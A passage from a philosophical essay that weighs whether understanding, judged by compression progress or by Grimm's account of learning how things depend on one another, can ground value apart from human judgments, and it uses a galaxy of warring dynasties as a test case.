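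Those who think the repair does more than import human judgments can reply that a bad measure does not make the thing it was meant to measure worthless. A machine that counted smiles would be a poor guide to happiness, but happiness would still be worth having. They can also accept that human judgments help a system get started but deny that its later discoveries depend on human values, just as a mathematician's theorems do not depend on the values of the teacher who introduced the subject. To explain what makes a discovery real, they could use compression progress or Grimm's idea of learning how things depend on one another, without following him in linking this to human well-being.

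This reply is coherent, and the experiments don't refute it. But its defenders must value understanding over novelty or complexity as such, and explain why understanding would matter to minds that might not care about it. The galaxy of warring dynasties also remains a problem, because it could contain a great deal of understanding alongside its slavery. Anyone who thinks that world is bad needs a second value, such as a concern for suffering, though that concern could extend beyond humans.
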